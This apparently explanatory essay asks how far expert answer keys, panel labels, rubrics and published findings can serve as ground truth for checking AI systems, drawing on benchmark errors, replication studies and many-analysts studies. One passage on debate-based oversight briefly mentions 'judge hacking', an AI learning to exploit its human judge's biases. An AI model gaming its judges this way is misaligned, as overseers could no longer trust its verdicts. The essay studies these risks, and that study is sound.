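# How reliable human scientific consensus is as ground truth for AI oversight

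## How do AI oversight schemes rely on experts and the literature?

AI oversight is the work of checking what AI systems do and correcting them when they go wrong. In most oversight, developers compare an AI's answer with something they already trust, usually an expert's opinion or a published result, and count a mismatch as the AI's mistake. The trusted judgment or text, which people use to score or train the AI, is the anchor. This method worked well enough while models knew far less than the experts. Now that the strongest models rival the people who write the tests, a mismatch may mean that the anchor is wrong.

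One question in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of 2,500 very hard questions written by academics, is about four distant stars. One observer sees the same angle between every pair of stars. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees stars 1 and 2 at a right angle and star 3 at 135 degrees to both. The task is to find (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) for the second observer, where θ₁₄ is the angle between stars 1 and 4. The reference answer, which the test treats as correct, was −√2. OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Sol answered 2 − √2 and got no credit. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had a physicist review the case. The physicist agreed with the model's answer and found an arithmetic error in the last line of the reference solution, after correct algebra.

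That leaves two experts in disagreement, with a machine on one side, but anyone can settle this dispute by checking the mathematics. A cosine never exceeds 1, so 1 − cos θ is never negative, and a ratio of two such numbers cannot be −√2. The correct value follows from special relativity, where a change of observer multiplies 1 − cos θ for any pair of stars by two factors, one for each star. Every star appears once in the product (1 − cos θ₁₂)(1 − cos θ₃₄) and once in (1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃), so both products change by the same factor. The products are equal for the first observer, who sees the same angle between every pair of stars, so they are also equal for the second. Substituting 90 degrees for θ₁₂ and 135 degrees for θ₂₃ gives 1 − cos θ₃₄ = (1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 + √2/2), so the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) is 2 − √2.

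Most disputes are harder to settle. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) excludes an HLE question on Basquin's law, which relates the stress on a material to the number of load cycles it survives. The solver has to assume a maximum number of cycles. The reference answer assumes 10⁷, but 10⁶ is just as standard, and a published paper supports each value. A model that assumes 10⁶ is marked wrong even if its algebra is correct.

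### Where human judgment enters

The most visible use of experts and the literature is to supply reference answers for tests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in 2026, its system card (the document in which a developer describes a new model's abilities and risks) included results on HLE and on HealthBench, a medical test. Experiments on AI monitors, which are models that read another model's written reasoning and flag errors in it, also use reference answers. Yeadon and colleagues point out that experimenters often give the monitor a trusted answer. Any mistake in that answer then passes into the monitoring.

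Human ratings are also used to train models. Anthropic engages workers through outside platforms for tasks including "preference selection", in which people choose between a model's responses. These choices are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *RubricArmor* (2026) gives the standard formulation: each response y to a query x receives a numerical reward s(x, y), and training adjusts the model to make its average reward over many queries as high as possible. A newer variant replaces the overall rating with a rubric, a list of checkable criteria. A second model marks each criterion 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail, and the reward is the fraction passed, so a medical reply that meets four of five criteria receives a reward of 0.8. Whoever writes the rubric has a lot of power, because if one of the criteria is medically wrong, the model is rewarded for following it.

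Human judges also take part in scalable oversight, the family of methods that let a weaker judge supervise an AI on tasks the judge cannot check unaided. In one such method, debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited non-experts to judge debates on ten scientific and technological topics, such as mirror life. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The experiment relies on both the judge's verdict, which would train the AI in a working system, and the researchers' own list of true and false statements, which they use to check that verdict. They call the danger that an AI learns to exploit its judge's biases "judge hacking".

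The arrangement is simpler in everyday use, where one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) separates two ways this can fail. The check itself may let a false claim through, as when someone tests a long sum by looking only at the last digit. Or the person may carry out a good check badly, as when someone redoes the whole sum but forgets to carry a one. Taking more care helps only with the second kind of failure.

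Finally, published papers are used as a standard for judging an AI's scientific claims. Scale AI's benchmark *SciPredict* tests whether models can predict the outcomes of real experiments. Each item describes the set-up of an experiment from a recent paper, such as x-ray measurements of warm, dense copper, and the reference answer is the outcome the paper reported. This assumes that the published result is correct. If it was a fluke, a model that correctly predicts what a sound experiment would show is marked wrong.

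### Four anchors that people run together

"Experts say" and "the literature shows" can each refer to very different things. The smallest is a single paper, which is one team's account of one piece of research and reflects both luck and the team's choices. *SciPredict* bases its items on single papers.

A hard test question usually comes from one expert. The error in the star problem is typical of one expert working alone, because a colleague would probably have caught it in half an hour.

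A panel's majority answer comes from several people answering separately and a rule that combines their answers, and the rule can matter as much as the people. Kucharski gives an example in *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* from GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments that people tagged with emotions. Five people tagged the comment "Good because I've been waiting since September!" Between them they chose excitement, joy, approval, relief, admiration, gratitude and desire. The rule kept any emotion that at least two people had picked, so the consensus label was "approval", which three of the five had not chosen.

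A consensus is settled when a field has stopped treating a claim as an open question after many groups, often with rival aims and different instruments, have tested it in ways that could have proved it wrong. Special relativity is an example. In the star problem, the reference answer and the correction both relied on it and differed only in their arithmetic. If ten specialists answer a questionnaire about last month's discovery, their answers are still a panel's opinion rather than a settled consensus, even if all ten agree.

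Evidence about the reliability of one of these sources of ground truth transfers poorly to the others. A high failure rate among single papers would not make relativity doubtful. The strong support for relativity is also not evidence that an individual expert's arithmetic is correct, although labeling a test "expert-verified" can easily give that impression.

### Random, systematic and correlated error

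Random errors are unrelated to the content of the question, and they shrink when people pool their judgments. Kucharski retells the classic example, a livestock competition that the statistician Francis Galton described in 1907. Hundreds of people guessed the weight of an ox. Some guessed high and some low, and the average was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight.

Systematic errors recur on the same kind of question, and pooling answers does not remove them. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a widely used dataset that classifies mushrooms as edible or poisonous based on a field guide. Its makers labeled every mushroom of unknown edibility poisonous. Any mistakes this caused are harmless mushrooms labeled poisonous, and everyone who copied from the same source would repeat them.

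Correlated errors are mistakes that several judges or papers share because they share training, methods or assumptions. For example, one question in UGPhysics, a test of undergraduate physics, asks whether a lightly damped particle on a spring can ever return to its equilibrium position sooner than a critically damped one. The reference answer was no. The physicist who reviewed it for Ansari and colleagues objected that critical damping gives only the fastest return without overshooting. A lightly damped particle can reach equilibrium sooner and then overshoot. Students often learn simply that "critical damping is fastest", so five physicists who all remember it that way could agree on the wrong answer.

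*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on data labelling, describes a shift from people writing labels to people approving labels that a model has proposed. It warns of anchoring, the tendency to go along with a plausible suggestion. If every checker sees the same suggestion, their mistakes will tend to coincide.

A little algebra shows how much the kind of error matters. Suppose n judges estimate a quantity. They share a bias b on this kind of question, each has a further error of typical size σ, and ρ is the correlation between any two judges' further errors. The expected squared error of their average is

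b² + ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/n.

Only the last term shrinks as the panel grows. With no bias, a σ of 100 pounds and 100 independent judges, the average is typically off by 10 pounds. If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.25, it is off by about 51 pounds, and even an infinite number of judges would only reduce that to 50.

The kind of error matters for training and testing too, even when the error rate is fixed. Suppose a test of 1,000 questions has 100 wrong reference answers, an error rate of 10 percent. If the 100 are scattered typing errors, they lower every good model's score by about the same amount and contain no pattern to learn. If all 100 come from one misunderstanding about damped motion, a model can learn the misunderstanding, and it will then outscore a model that knows the physics.

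### What it means for a finding to hold up

There are several ways to ask whether a published result is right, and each needs its own name. Suppose a team teaches a memory technique to 50 students, leaves another 50 alone, and reports that the trained group did better on a test.

Reproducibility means that rerunning the team's code on the team's data gives the reported result. Analytic robustness means that other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result, for example after leaving out students who missed a session or adjusting for age. Replicability means that testing the same claim on new data, here from new students, gives a similar result. A result can pass the first two checks and fail on new students because the first hundred happened to be unusual. A result can also replicate every time and still mislead. If the test measures writing speed more than memory, every repetition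 with that test will have the same flaw.

Effect size is a standardised measure of how strong an effect is. One common measure, Cohen's d, is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. If students who received training average 75 points, those who didn't average 70, and the spread is 10, then d is 0.5. Another, Pearson's r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight-line relation. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no such relation.

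Researchers compute a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the technique did nothing. By convention, they call the result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the finding is false, and it depends heavily on the number of people in the study. An effect size (d) of 0.5 gives a p of about 0.01 with 50 students per group, which is significant, but about 0.12 with 20 per group, which is not.

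This makes failed replications hard to count. Suppose the second study is the one with 20 students per group. It failed by the usual criterion, which requires a significant result in the same direction as the original. Yet it found an effect of the same size, and the two studies together are stronger evidence for the technique than the first alone. *Critically Engaged Pragmatism* (Lee, 2026) describes this dispute and reports that some epidemiologists would rather combine the old and new data and test whether the total is significant. Other researchers rely on the replication team's own verdict, or check whether the original effect lies within the new study's margin of error. A replication rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which criterion was used.

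### The dispute over "ground truth"

Machine-learning researchers usually call their reference answers "ground truth". Högberg and colleagues object that every ground truth is made by people, who decide what to observe, which categories to use and whose judgment counts. Different decisions would have given different answers. In one catalogue of Martian craters, for instance, a crater counted as fresh only if there were pictures of the site from both before and after the impact, so a new crater in a spot that no spacecraft had photographed earlier was not "fresh". Högberg and colleagues also reject the idea that experts are always right or neutrally record what is there, since medical experts disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier readings.

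Munir and colleagues regard ground truth as something people construct. They think that treating disagreement among labellers as noise discards information, because people with different life experiences reasonably interpret the same sentence differently.

How far this holds depends on the question. It seems right for the Reddit comment, and Kucharski lists some honest ways to proceed: copy one named expert, accept the output of a stated rule as the target, or predict the whole spread of human answers. It seems wrong for the four stars, because although people chose the problem and its wording, the ratio was then 2 − √2 regardless of the answer key. Much of science lies between these cases, where there is a fact to be right about but people make many choices in how they investigate it.

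The better reply to the objection is that an imperfect standard can still be useful, and critics of such standards largely accept this. Högberg and colleagues call making ground truths a necessary, pragmatic step, and ask only that people treat the result as reliable in a particular context. Lee also ties reliability to a purpose, and warns about what happens when that purpose changes. The journal impact factor was meant to help librarians decide which journals to buy, but others then used it to grade individual scientists. Likewise, the mushroom labels are sensible for deciding what not to eat but poor for estimating how many species are poisonous.

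The same reasoning applies to a test in which, say, 5 percent of the reference answers are wrong. The test can still be used to distinguish a model that scores 40 percent from one that scores 70. But a model that answered every question correctly would score 95, and a model could score higher only by repeating some of the wrong answers.

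## How often do published findings hold up in new data?

The most direct way to check how far a single paper can be trusted as ground truth is to test its claims again on new data. Researchers have done this for several hundred findings in the social sciences, and about half held up by the usual criterion, a significant result in the same direction. The share seems to be lower in laboratory biology, and nobody appears to have measured it in physics and chemistry. The same success rate is consistent with very different shares of true claims, so these results don't show that half of the claims are true.

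### The SCORE replications

The broadest evidence comes from SCORE, a large project funded by the US military research agency DARPA to check published claims in the social and behavioural sciences. For the replication part of SCORE, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers on new data. Other parts reran or varied the original analyses on the original data.

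The replication project started with a random sample of 3,900 papers that 62 journals had published between 2009 and 2018, in business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. It opened 1,500 of these for replication, selecting one claim from most of them and several from 200. Every claim was a positive result, meaning that the paper reported an effect, usually with a p-value below 0.05. Selection was no longer random after that, because a paper went forward only if a team with the right skills and enough money wanted to take it on. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164. Psychology made up 24 percent of the original sample but 35 percent of the papers whose replications were finished.

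Each team registered its plan before starting and used the original materials where it could get them. Reviewers, including an original author if one agreed to help, checked the plan first. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original studies had not. The median sample was 545, against 206 in the original studies, which gave the replications high statistical power (the chance of getting a significant result if the effect is real and has the assumed size). For effects as large as the original papers reported, the median power was 99.6 percent, and 86 percent of the replications had power of at least 75 percent. If the reported effect sizes had been accurate, roughly nine in ten replications should have succeeded.

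Tyner and colleagues found that 49.3 percent of 164 papers replicated, with a margin of error from 43.8 to 54.7 percent. This figure gives each paper equal weight, so a paper with three claims, two of which replicated, counts as two thirds of a success. The total was 80.8 successes. If every claim counts separately, 151 of 274 replicated, or 55.1 percent. The rate was lowest in economics (42.5 percent) and highest in education (63.1 percent), but teams completed replications for only 13 education papers, and the differences between fields were no larger than chance would produce.

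The effects also shrank. The median Pearson's r fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The square of r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that is associated with the other, which fell from about 6 percent to 1 percent. The new effect was smaller than the old one in 80 percent of the papers that allowed a comparison. This may matter more than the success rate for anyone who uses papers to score an AI. A test that uses published effect sizes as reference answers will often penalise a model for giving a smaller and more realistic number.

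### Why the definitions of success disagree

Tyner and colleagues also scored the replications by 13 different definitions of success, and the success rates ranged from 28.6 to 74.8 percent. Some of this spread arises because not every definition suits every kind of study, so the rates cover somewhat different sets of papers, but most of it has a more basic cause.

Take an imaginary finding with the median numbers from SCORE. The original study reports an r of 0.25 from 206 people, and the replication finds 0.10 from 545 people. The original's margin of error then runs from about 0.12 to 0.37, and the replication's from about 0.02 to 0.18. The replication's p-value is about 0.02. Six of the 13 definitions give these verdicts:

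| What counts as success | Verdict on the example | Success rate in SCORE |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new data together give a significant effect | Success | 74.8% |
| The new effect is not significantly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | Success | 69.3% |
| The new effect lies in the range expected from the original, allowing for error in both studies | Success | 51.2% |
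| The new effect is significant and in the same direction | Success | 49.3% |
| The new effect lies within the original's margin of error | Failure | 38.6% |
| The original effect lies within the replication's margin of error | Failure | 28.6% |

The most generous definition pools the old data with the new. Every original result in the sample was positive, so pooling favors each claim and carries any exaggeration in the original into the combined estimate. The strictest definition is biased against the claims because it requires the original estimate to fall within the replication's margin of error. A larger replication has a narrower margin, so the original estimate is more likely to fall outside it, even when both studies find an effect. A replication that finds a much bigger effect than the original also counts as a failure.

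The psychologist Daniël Lakens thinks most of these definitions are irrelevant. *There are 13 ways to analyse a replication study* (Lakens, 2026) argues that a replication should retest the original claim by the rule used to make it. This means checking whether the new result is significant in the same direction and whether the effect is of similar size. Lakens sees no sense in taking a median across all 13 definitions. This seems right, and it applies to AI testing too. The 49.3 percent success rate is the relevant figure when a reference answer gives only the direction of an effect, but the shrinkage in effect size from 0.25 to 0.10 is the better guide when the answer gives a size.

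### Laboratory biology

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative repeated biomedical experiments from a broad sample of Brazilian papers, without singling out famous or suspicious ones. Its coordinators explain in eLife's *Reproducibility* that they chose 20 experiments for each of three common methods: a chemical test on cultured cells, a technique for measuring gene activity, and a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. They assigned each experiment to three laboratories, for a planned 180 replications. The laboratories delivered data for 143 of them, covering 56 experiments.

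The laboratories did not know the original results or who had obtained them. Each wrote its own protocol from the published description, which usually had many gaps. A committee that had not seen the results then excluded almost a third of the replications as invalid, because laboratories had departed from the protocol, kept incomplete records or used samples with too little biological variation. That left 97 replications of 47 experiments.

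Success rates ranged from 15 to 45 percent, depending on the criterion. When the coordinators combined the replications of each experiment, 19 percent of the experiments gave a significant effect in the original direction. In 15 percent, at least half of the individual replications were significant. In 40 percent, at least half of the laboratories that replicated the experiment judged the replication a success. The coordinators later found errors in their compiled data and revised the overall range to 20 to 44 percent.

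The 45 percent figure counts a finding as replicated if the original effect lay within the range predicted from the replications for another study. A similar criterion gave a middling rate in SCORE, but here it gave the highest. Laboratories that repeated the same experiment often got quite different results, so the predicted range was wide and many original effects fell inside it. This variation also makes a statistically significant result harder to get, so the low figures probably understate how many of the findings are real. The high figures partly reflect how little the replications could rule out.

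The coordinators had expected the explanations familiar from psychology, such as selective publication and flexible analysis. They came to put more weight on the difficulty of the techniques, since laboratories with no stake in the outcome still disagreed. This makes it harder to use such papers as ground truth. A second paper can expose a fluke in the first, but if competent laboratories get different answers from the same instructions, it is not clear which answer to treat as correct.

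Two older projects gave similar results. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published the first large set of replications in psychology. Of the 97 that *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism* (van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek, 2026) includes in its database, 35 percent were significant. In 2021 the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology reported replications of experiments from highly cited papers. Among the effects that were originally positive, 39 percent were significant again in the same direction, and the typical effect was 85 percent smaller than the original. The teams finished only about a quarter of the experiments they had planned.

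### Physics, chemistry and machine learning

No one seems to have repeated the experiments behind a broad sample of new claims from physics or chemistry journals. The nearest substitute is to compare independent measurements of the same quantity. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and divided the gap between each pair by their combined stated uncertainty. If the stated uncertainties were right and errors followed the usual bell curve, a gap of more than five times the combined uncertainty would occur less than once in a million comparisons. Gaps that large occurred in 2.4 percent of comparisons in particle physics and 3.3 percent in nuclear physics.

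The figure for Bailey's medical data was no worse, at 2.0 percent. The worst figure, 12 percent, came from studies in which several laboratories measured the same thing without knowing the expected answer or one another's results. These studies covered analytical chemistry, toxicology and other fields, and their results are probably the closest thing chemistry has to a replication rate.

Errors of this kind can be very hard to foresee. For years physicists at LEP, a large particle collider near Geneva, did not realise that passing electric trains were affecting their measurements of a particle's mass. Current leaked from the rails, ran through the collider's vacuum pipe and disturbed the magnetic field.

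A measurement can miss by many times its stated uncertainty and still be very close to the true value, so none of this means that 2 or 3 percent of physics is false. For example, according to *Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (2019), published values of the gravitational constant scatter 4.2 times more widely than their typical stated uncertainty, yet the scatter is less than 0.02 percent of the constant. It would therefore be safe to use the first three digits in a test, but not to treat a single laboratory's fifth digit as correct.

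Bailey also included only quantities that at least five groups had measured, so the figures do not show how often surprising new claims fail. Specialists have questioned some of those claims. *Sharing data to make science more reliable*, from the French national research organisation CNRS, describes work by Sergey Frolov and colleagues on signals that physicists have taken as signs of exotic "topological" states of matter. Such signals often arise when researchers fine-tune a complex sample until the pattern they want appears. This warning concerns one area and does not give a failure rate for the field.

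In machine learning, most checks reuse the original datasets, so they test reproducibility more than replicability. Edward Raff tried to rebuild the methods of 255 papers without using their authors' code, and reported in 2019 that 162 attempts (63.5 percent) had succeeded. *Position: Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) explains that an attempt counted as a success if at least 75 percent of the paper's claims were confirmed.

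*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce one selected result from each of 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. The best agent reproduced 41 percent of the results when the authors had released code, data and trained models. The best rate was 27 percent without the trained models and 15 percent without code.

These numbers are weak evidence of how many of the papers are wrong, because a human or a better agent might well have succeeded where these agents failed. The four agents were not among the year's strongest, and they usually stopped early. Failed attempts used an average of 29 percent of the available computing time. The most common mistake was to write a whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers.

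### From replication rate to share of true claims

Suppose that every published claim is either true or false. A replication of a true claim succeeds with probability w. If the claim is false, meaning that there is no effect at all, a replication still gives a significant result 5 percent of the time, and half of those results happen to point in the original direction. So a false claim passes 2.5 percent of the time. If t is the share of true claims, then

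success rate = w × t + 0.025 × (1 − t),

and therefore

t = (success rate − 0.025) / (w − 0.025).

With SCORE's success rate of 0.493 and w at 0.9, t is 0.468/0.875, or about 53 percent. It rises to about 69 percent if w is 0.7 and to nearly 99 percent if w is 0.5. The share of true claims could therefore be anywhere from about half to almost all, depending on w, which nobody has measured directly.

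The median power was 99.6 percent for detecting effects as large as the original papers reported, but those effects were probably exaggerated, so setting w close to 1 may be too high. A study with 545 people will almost always detect an r of 0.25, but it will detect an r of 0.10 only about 65 percent of the time. If many true effects are that small, w is well below 0.9, and more of the failed claims are true than a w close to 1 would imply.

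Van Zwet and colleagues object to this set-up. They argue that few effects are exactly zero and that no finite study can tell a zero effect from a tiny one. They also argue that most studies fall somewhere between having almost no chance of detecting an effect and being very likely to detect it. If a study with a 20 percent chance of a significant result gets one, a repetition will usually fail to. They therefore estimate the chance that a significant result has the right direction instead. From a model fitted to about 180,000 studies in 16 collections, they conclude that this chance is high. They put it at 99 percent for the significant claims in SCORE's sample, although they would expect only 73 percent of those claims to be significant again in an exact repetition of the same size.

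The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack reaches a similar view by another method in *Heterogeneity in the Replicability of Psychological and Social Sciences* (2026). He looked at how strong the original evidence was for 222 significant results from SCORE and the 2015 psychology project. His analysis suggests that at most 6 percent were false positives, or 26 percent on the most pessimistic reading of the data.

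One result from SCORE does not fit the true-or-false model, under which single papers would be a fairly good guide to the direction of an effect. In 16 of 164 papers (9.7 percent), the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction. Under the model, this should rarely happen except when the original claim is false, and then only 2.5 percent of the time. That would give about four papers if every claim in the sample were false, and about two if 47 percent were.

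The reversals also count against the more optimistic estimates. A claim with a 99 percent chance of having the right sign should hardly ever reverse. Van Zwet and colleagues assume that the original estimates are unbiased and that the replication measures exactly the same effect, and they say their optimism does not extend to studies with suspect methods. The reversals suggest that at least one of these assumptions fails fairly often. Schimmack's method also looks too optimistic. It predicts that 68 percent of the 222 results should have replicated, but only about 43 percent did, even though the new samples were often larger.

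A third group of claims can improve the simple model: those whose effect is real in the new data but runs the other way. If replications detect 90 percent of real effects in either direction, the SCORE results imply that about 54 percent of claims are true, 36 percent have no effect and 10 percent are reversed. If they detect 70 percent, the shares are about 70, 17 and 13 percent. The share of true claims is close to the earlier estimates, but the model now separates two kinds of error. An AI trained on claims with no real effect learns to expect effects that will not occur, while one trained on reversed claims will recommend the opposite of what works, at least in the replication's setting.

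### Could the replications be at fault?

Tyner and colleagues accept that a replication can fail because it was done badly, and that one failure does not show that the original was wrong. But two results give reason to doubt that bad replications explain most of the failures. If teams often made mistakes in collecting data, teams that used existing datasets should have succeeded clearly more often than teams that collected new data. They succeeded for 51.4 percent of papers, compared with 47.8 percent for the teams that collected new data, a difference well within chance (though the two groups also covered different fields). In the Brazilian project, the replications that the committee excluded had succeeded about as often as the ones it kept.

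A better explanation for some failures is that the world had changed, or that the new participants differed from the old. One original study looked at plumbing firms that tried to come first in the Yellow Pages by choosing names beginning with "A" or a number. By the 2020 replication, customers were using Google. Schimmack examined 36 replications of results with very strong original evidence, meaning that the estimated effect was more than six times its standard error. Two language models rated how closely each replication matched the original in its participants, materials, design, period and execution. Of the 24 close matches, 21 succeeded (88 percent), compared with 6 of the other 12.

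These are small numbers from an exploratory analysis, but they suggest that anyone who has to build a test from single papers should prefer results with very strong evidence and state the study's time and place in the question. The plumbing study may have been right about its own period, but it would be wrong as a timeless reference answer about how to name a business.

SCORE's restriction to positive results also matters. If a study needs a p-value below 0.05 to be included, studies that overestimated their effects by chance are more likely to qualify, and those effects will tend to shrink when the study is repeated. This is regression to the mean, and it would occur even if every scientist were honest and careful. To see how much SCORE's own filter contributed, Tyner and colleagues identified every outcome in 200 papers, significant or not. Almost 90 percent were significant, so the filter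 removed little that journals or authors had not already removed. A benchmark built from published papers inherits the same selection. The restriction also means that SCORE provides no evidence on how often papers that report no effect are right.

Rubin's *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?* (2026) questions whether the rate is low. Nobody has said what the right rate would be, and a field that tested only safe ideas could replicate nearly all its findings while learning almost nothing. Across six earlier projects, people had expected about 63 percent of findings to replicate, and about 50 percent did. Rubin doubts that this 13-point gap amounts to a crisis. That is a reasonable defence of exploratory science, but a bold hypothesis that turns out to be wrong would still be a mistake in an answer key, even if it may have been worth publishing.

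Finally, the papers in SCORE date from 2009 to 2018. The success rate showed no significant trend over that period, but many journals have since begun to require authors to share their data and code. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) suggests that newer papers might therefore do better. That is plausible, but SCORE cannot test it. Even if newer papers do better, an AI that learns from the scientific literature will also learn from the older ones.

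## How much do analysts differ when given the same data?

When a replication fails, the original sample or the original analysis may have been unusual. In a many-analysts study, many analysts independently use the same dataset to answer the same question. Any differences in their answers therefore come from how they analysed the data, though agreement cannot rule out that the sample was a fluke. The answers differ widely on effect sizes and less on conclusions. Across 100 social-science papers, about a third of reanalyses came close to the published effect size, and about three quarters supported the published conclusion.

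### The choices behind a result

One question in a large finance project was whether the market for futures on a European share index had become more or less efficient. *AI “Errors”* (Huang, Menkveld and Yu, 2026) describes the decisions an analyst must make to answer it.

An analyst studying market efficiency must first decide what the term means. Economists usually call a market efficient if past prices do not help to predict future ones, which can be tested in several ways. Analysts can measure autocorrelation, the tendency of a price change to continue or reverse the previous one, or the variance ratio, which compares how much prices vary over long and short intervals. Some analysts then exclude the first and last minutes of trading, the weeks when contracts are settled, or extreme values. The analyst also picks a model, such as a straight line fitted to the whole period or the average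 percentage change from one period to the next. Finally, the analyst decides how to calculate the margin of error and what counts as statistically significant. For this question alone, Huang and colleagues work with seven decisions that have two to five options each, which together allow 1,440 different analyses.

Even a small technical choice can reverse the answer. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) asked 150 AI agents a similar question about an American fund. Prices are predictable whether their movements tend to continue or to reverse, so agents that used autocorrelation had to decide whether to keep its sign or only its strength. The median estimate was a rise of 1.6 percent a year among agents that dropped the sign and a fall of 0.6 percent among those that kept it.

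Mistakes in the code add to the spread too, so not all of it reflects defensible choices.

### The first many-analysts studies

In the best-known early example, published in 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not (recounted in Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, 2026). In 2020 Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported that teams analysing the same brain scans had reached conflicting conclusions.

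In 2022 Nate Breznau and colleagues gave 73 teams the same survey data and asked them to test the hypothesis that immigration reduces public support for social policy. The estimates ran from strongly negative to strongly positive. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) examined 342 of the statistical models from 20 of these teams, chosen at random. About 22 percent showed a significant negative effect, 19 percent showed a significant positive one, and the rest showed no significant effect. Teams also summarised similar results differently. Across all 73, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the written conclusions.

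In the finance project, which was larger still, Albert Menkveld and colleagues had 164 teams test six hypotheses on 720 million trades. The work took about 27 person-years. A quarter of the teams reported that market efficiency fell by at least 6.2 percent a year, and another quarter reported that it rose by at least 0.5 percent a year. Menkveld and colleagues named this kind of spread the nonstandard error, by analogy with the standard error, which measures uncertainty from sampling. The two errors were about the same size. If they are also independent, the combined uncertainty of an estimate is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4, times what a paper normally reports.

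### A random sample of papers

The organisers of these studies chose their own questions and may have chosen unusually contentious ones. To find out how much analysts typically differ, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues took one claim from each of 100 papers drawn from a stratified random sample (*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, 2026). This was part of SCORE, the project that also replicated 164 papers. The 457 analysts, each working alone with the original data and paper, completed 504 reanalyses, with at least five for each claim.

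In the first of two tasks, each analyst analysed the data however they liked and decided whether the claim held. In 74 percent of cases they reached the same conclusion as the original authors. In 24 percent they found no effect or could not tell, and in 2 percent they found the opposite effect. Every analyst agreed with the original authors on 34 of the 100 claims, and more than half of the analysts agreed on 80.

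In the second task, analysts followed instructions on matters such as which participants to leave out, and produced a single number that could be compared with one in the paper. Of the 396 estimates that allowed a comparison, 34 percent were within 0.05 of the original Cohen's d and 57 percent were within 0.20. Only 5 of 95 papers had every estimate within 0.05.

These analysts' effect sizes differed from the published ones by more than 0.20 in 43 percent of cases, and their conclusions about whether the data support the claim differed from the published conclusions in 26 percent. A grader who used the published results as the answer key would mark all of these answers wrong.

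The disagreement was concentrated in certain claims. If every analysis had the same 74 percent chance of supporting the original conclusion, all five analysts would support it about 22 percent of the time, and a majority would support it about 88 percent of the time. The actual figures were 34 and 80 percent. Some claims therefore hold under almost any reasonable analysis while others depend heavily on the analyst, and a few independent reanalyses can help distinguish the two.

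The median effect size also fell by about a fifth, from d = 0.43 in the original papers to 0.35 in the reanalyses. Aczel and colleagues cannot tell whether the original authors favoured large effects or the reanalysts favoured small ones. Effects shrank much more, and reversed more often, in SCORE's replications, which covered a different set of papers. A published result seems more likely to change when it is tested on new data than when a new analyst reanalyses the original data.

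### Expertise, quality and sample size

There is little sign that the disagreement came from weaker analysts. Analysts who rated their own statistical expertise higher came about as close to the original results as those who rated it lower, but this is a weak test because most rated themselves near the top of the scale. Other volunteers reviewed the quality of a subset of the analyses. The original conclusions held up somewhat more often in analyses they rated medium than in those they rated high, though this difference may well be noise. The reviewers read descriptions of the analyses and did not check the code, so they could have missed programming errors.

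Larger samples did not bring analysts' results closer together either. More data shrink the standard error, but analysts still have to choose which variable to use and which people to exclude.

The type of study mattered more. Among estimates from experiments, 44 percent were within 0.05 of the original, compared with 28 percent for observational studies, in which researchers only record what happens. All the analysts supported the original conclusion for nearly half of the experimental claims and less than a third of the observational ones. A likely reason is that an experimenter who assigns people to groups at random has fewer background differences to adjust for. Results differed little between economics, political science and psychology. Aczel and colleagues ran no significance tests on these comparisons. Still, on this evidence, a simple experiment is a safer source of reference answers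 than a large observational dataset.

Access to the original paper may have made results more alike, by drawing analysts towards the published method, or more varied, by tempting some of them to find something new.

### Can anyone rerun the original analysis?

SCORE had tried to rerun most of the original analyses before Aczel and colleagues chose the 100 papers, and they left out any paper for which the rerun failed or nobody could get the data.

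That filter removes many papers. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers and got them from the original researchers for 144 (24 percent). The share was about half in political science and about 3 percent in education. For 38 other papers, they could obtain source data, such as census records, and try to rebuild the dataset. Of the 143 papers they tested in all, they reproduced the reported numbers exactly for about 54 percent and at least approximately for 74 percent, meaning within 15 percent of the original values, or within 0.05 for p-values.

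Reproduction depended heavily on whether authors had shared their data and code. The Center for Open Science reports that 91 percent of papers with both were at least approximately reproduced, compared with 38 percent of papers whose dataset had to be rebuilt. Many failures in the second group may only mean that the paper left out a step, so it would be wrong to conclude that 26 percent of papers report false numbers. For most of the papers without shared data, outsiders cannot check the numbers at all.

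### Are the questions just too vague?

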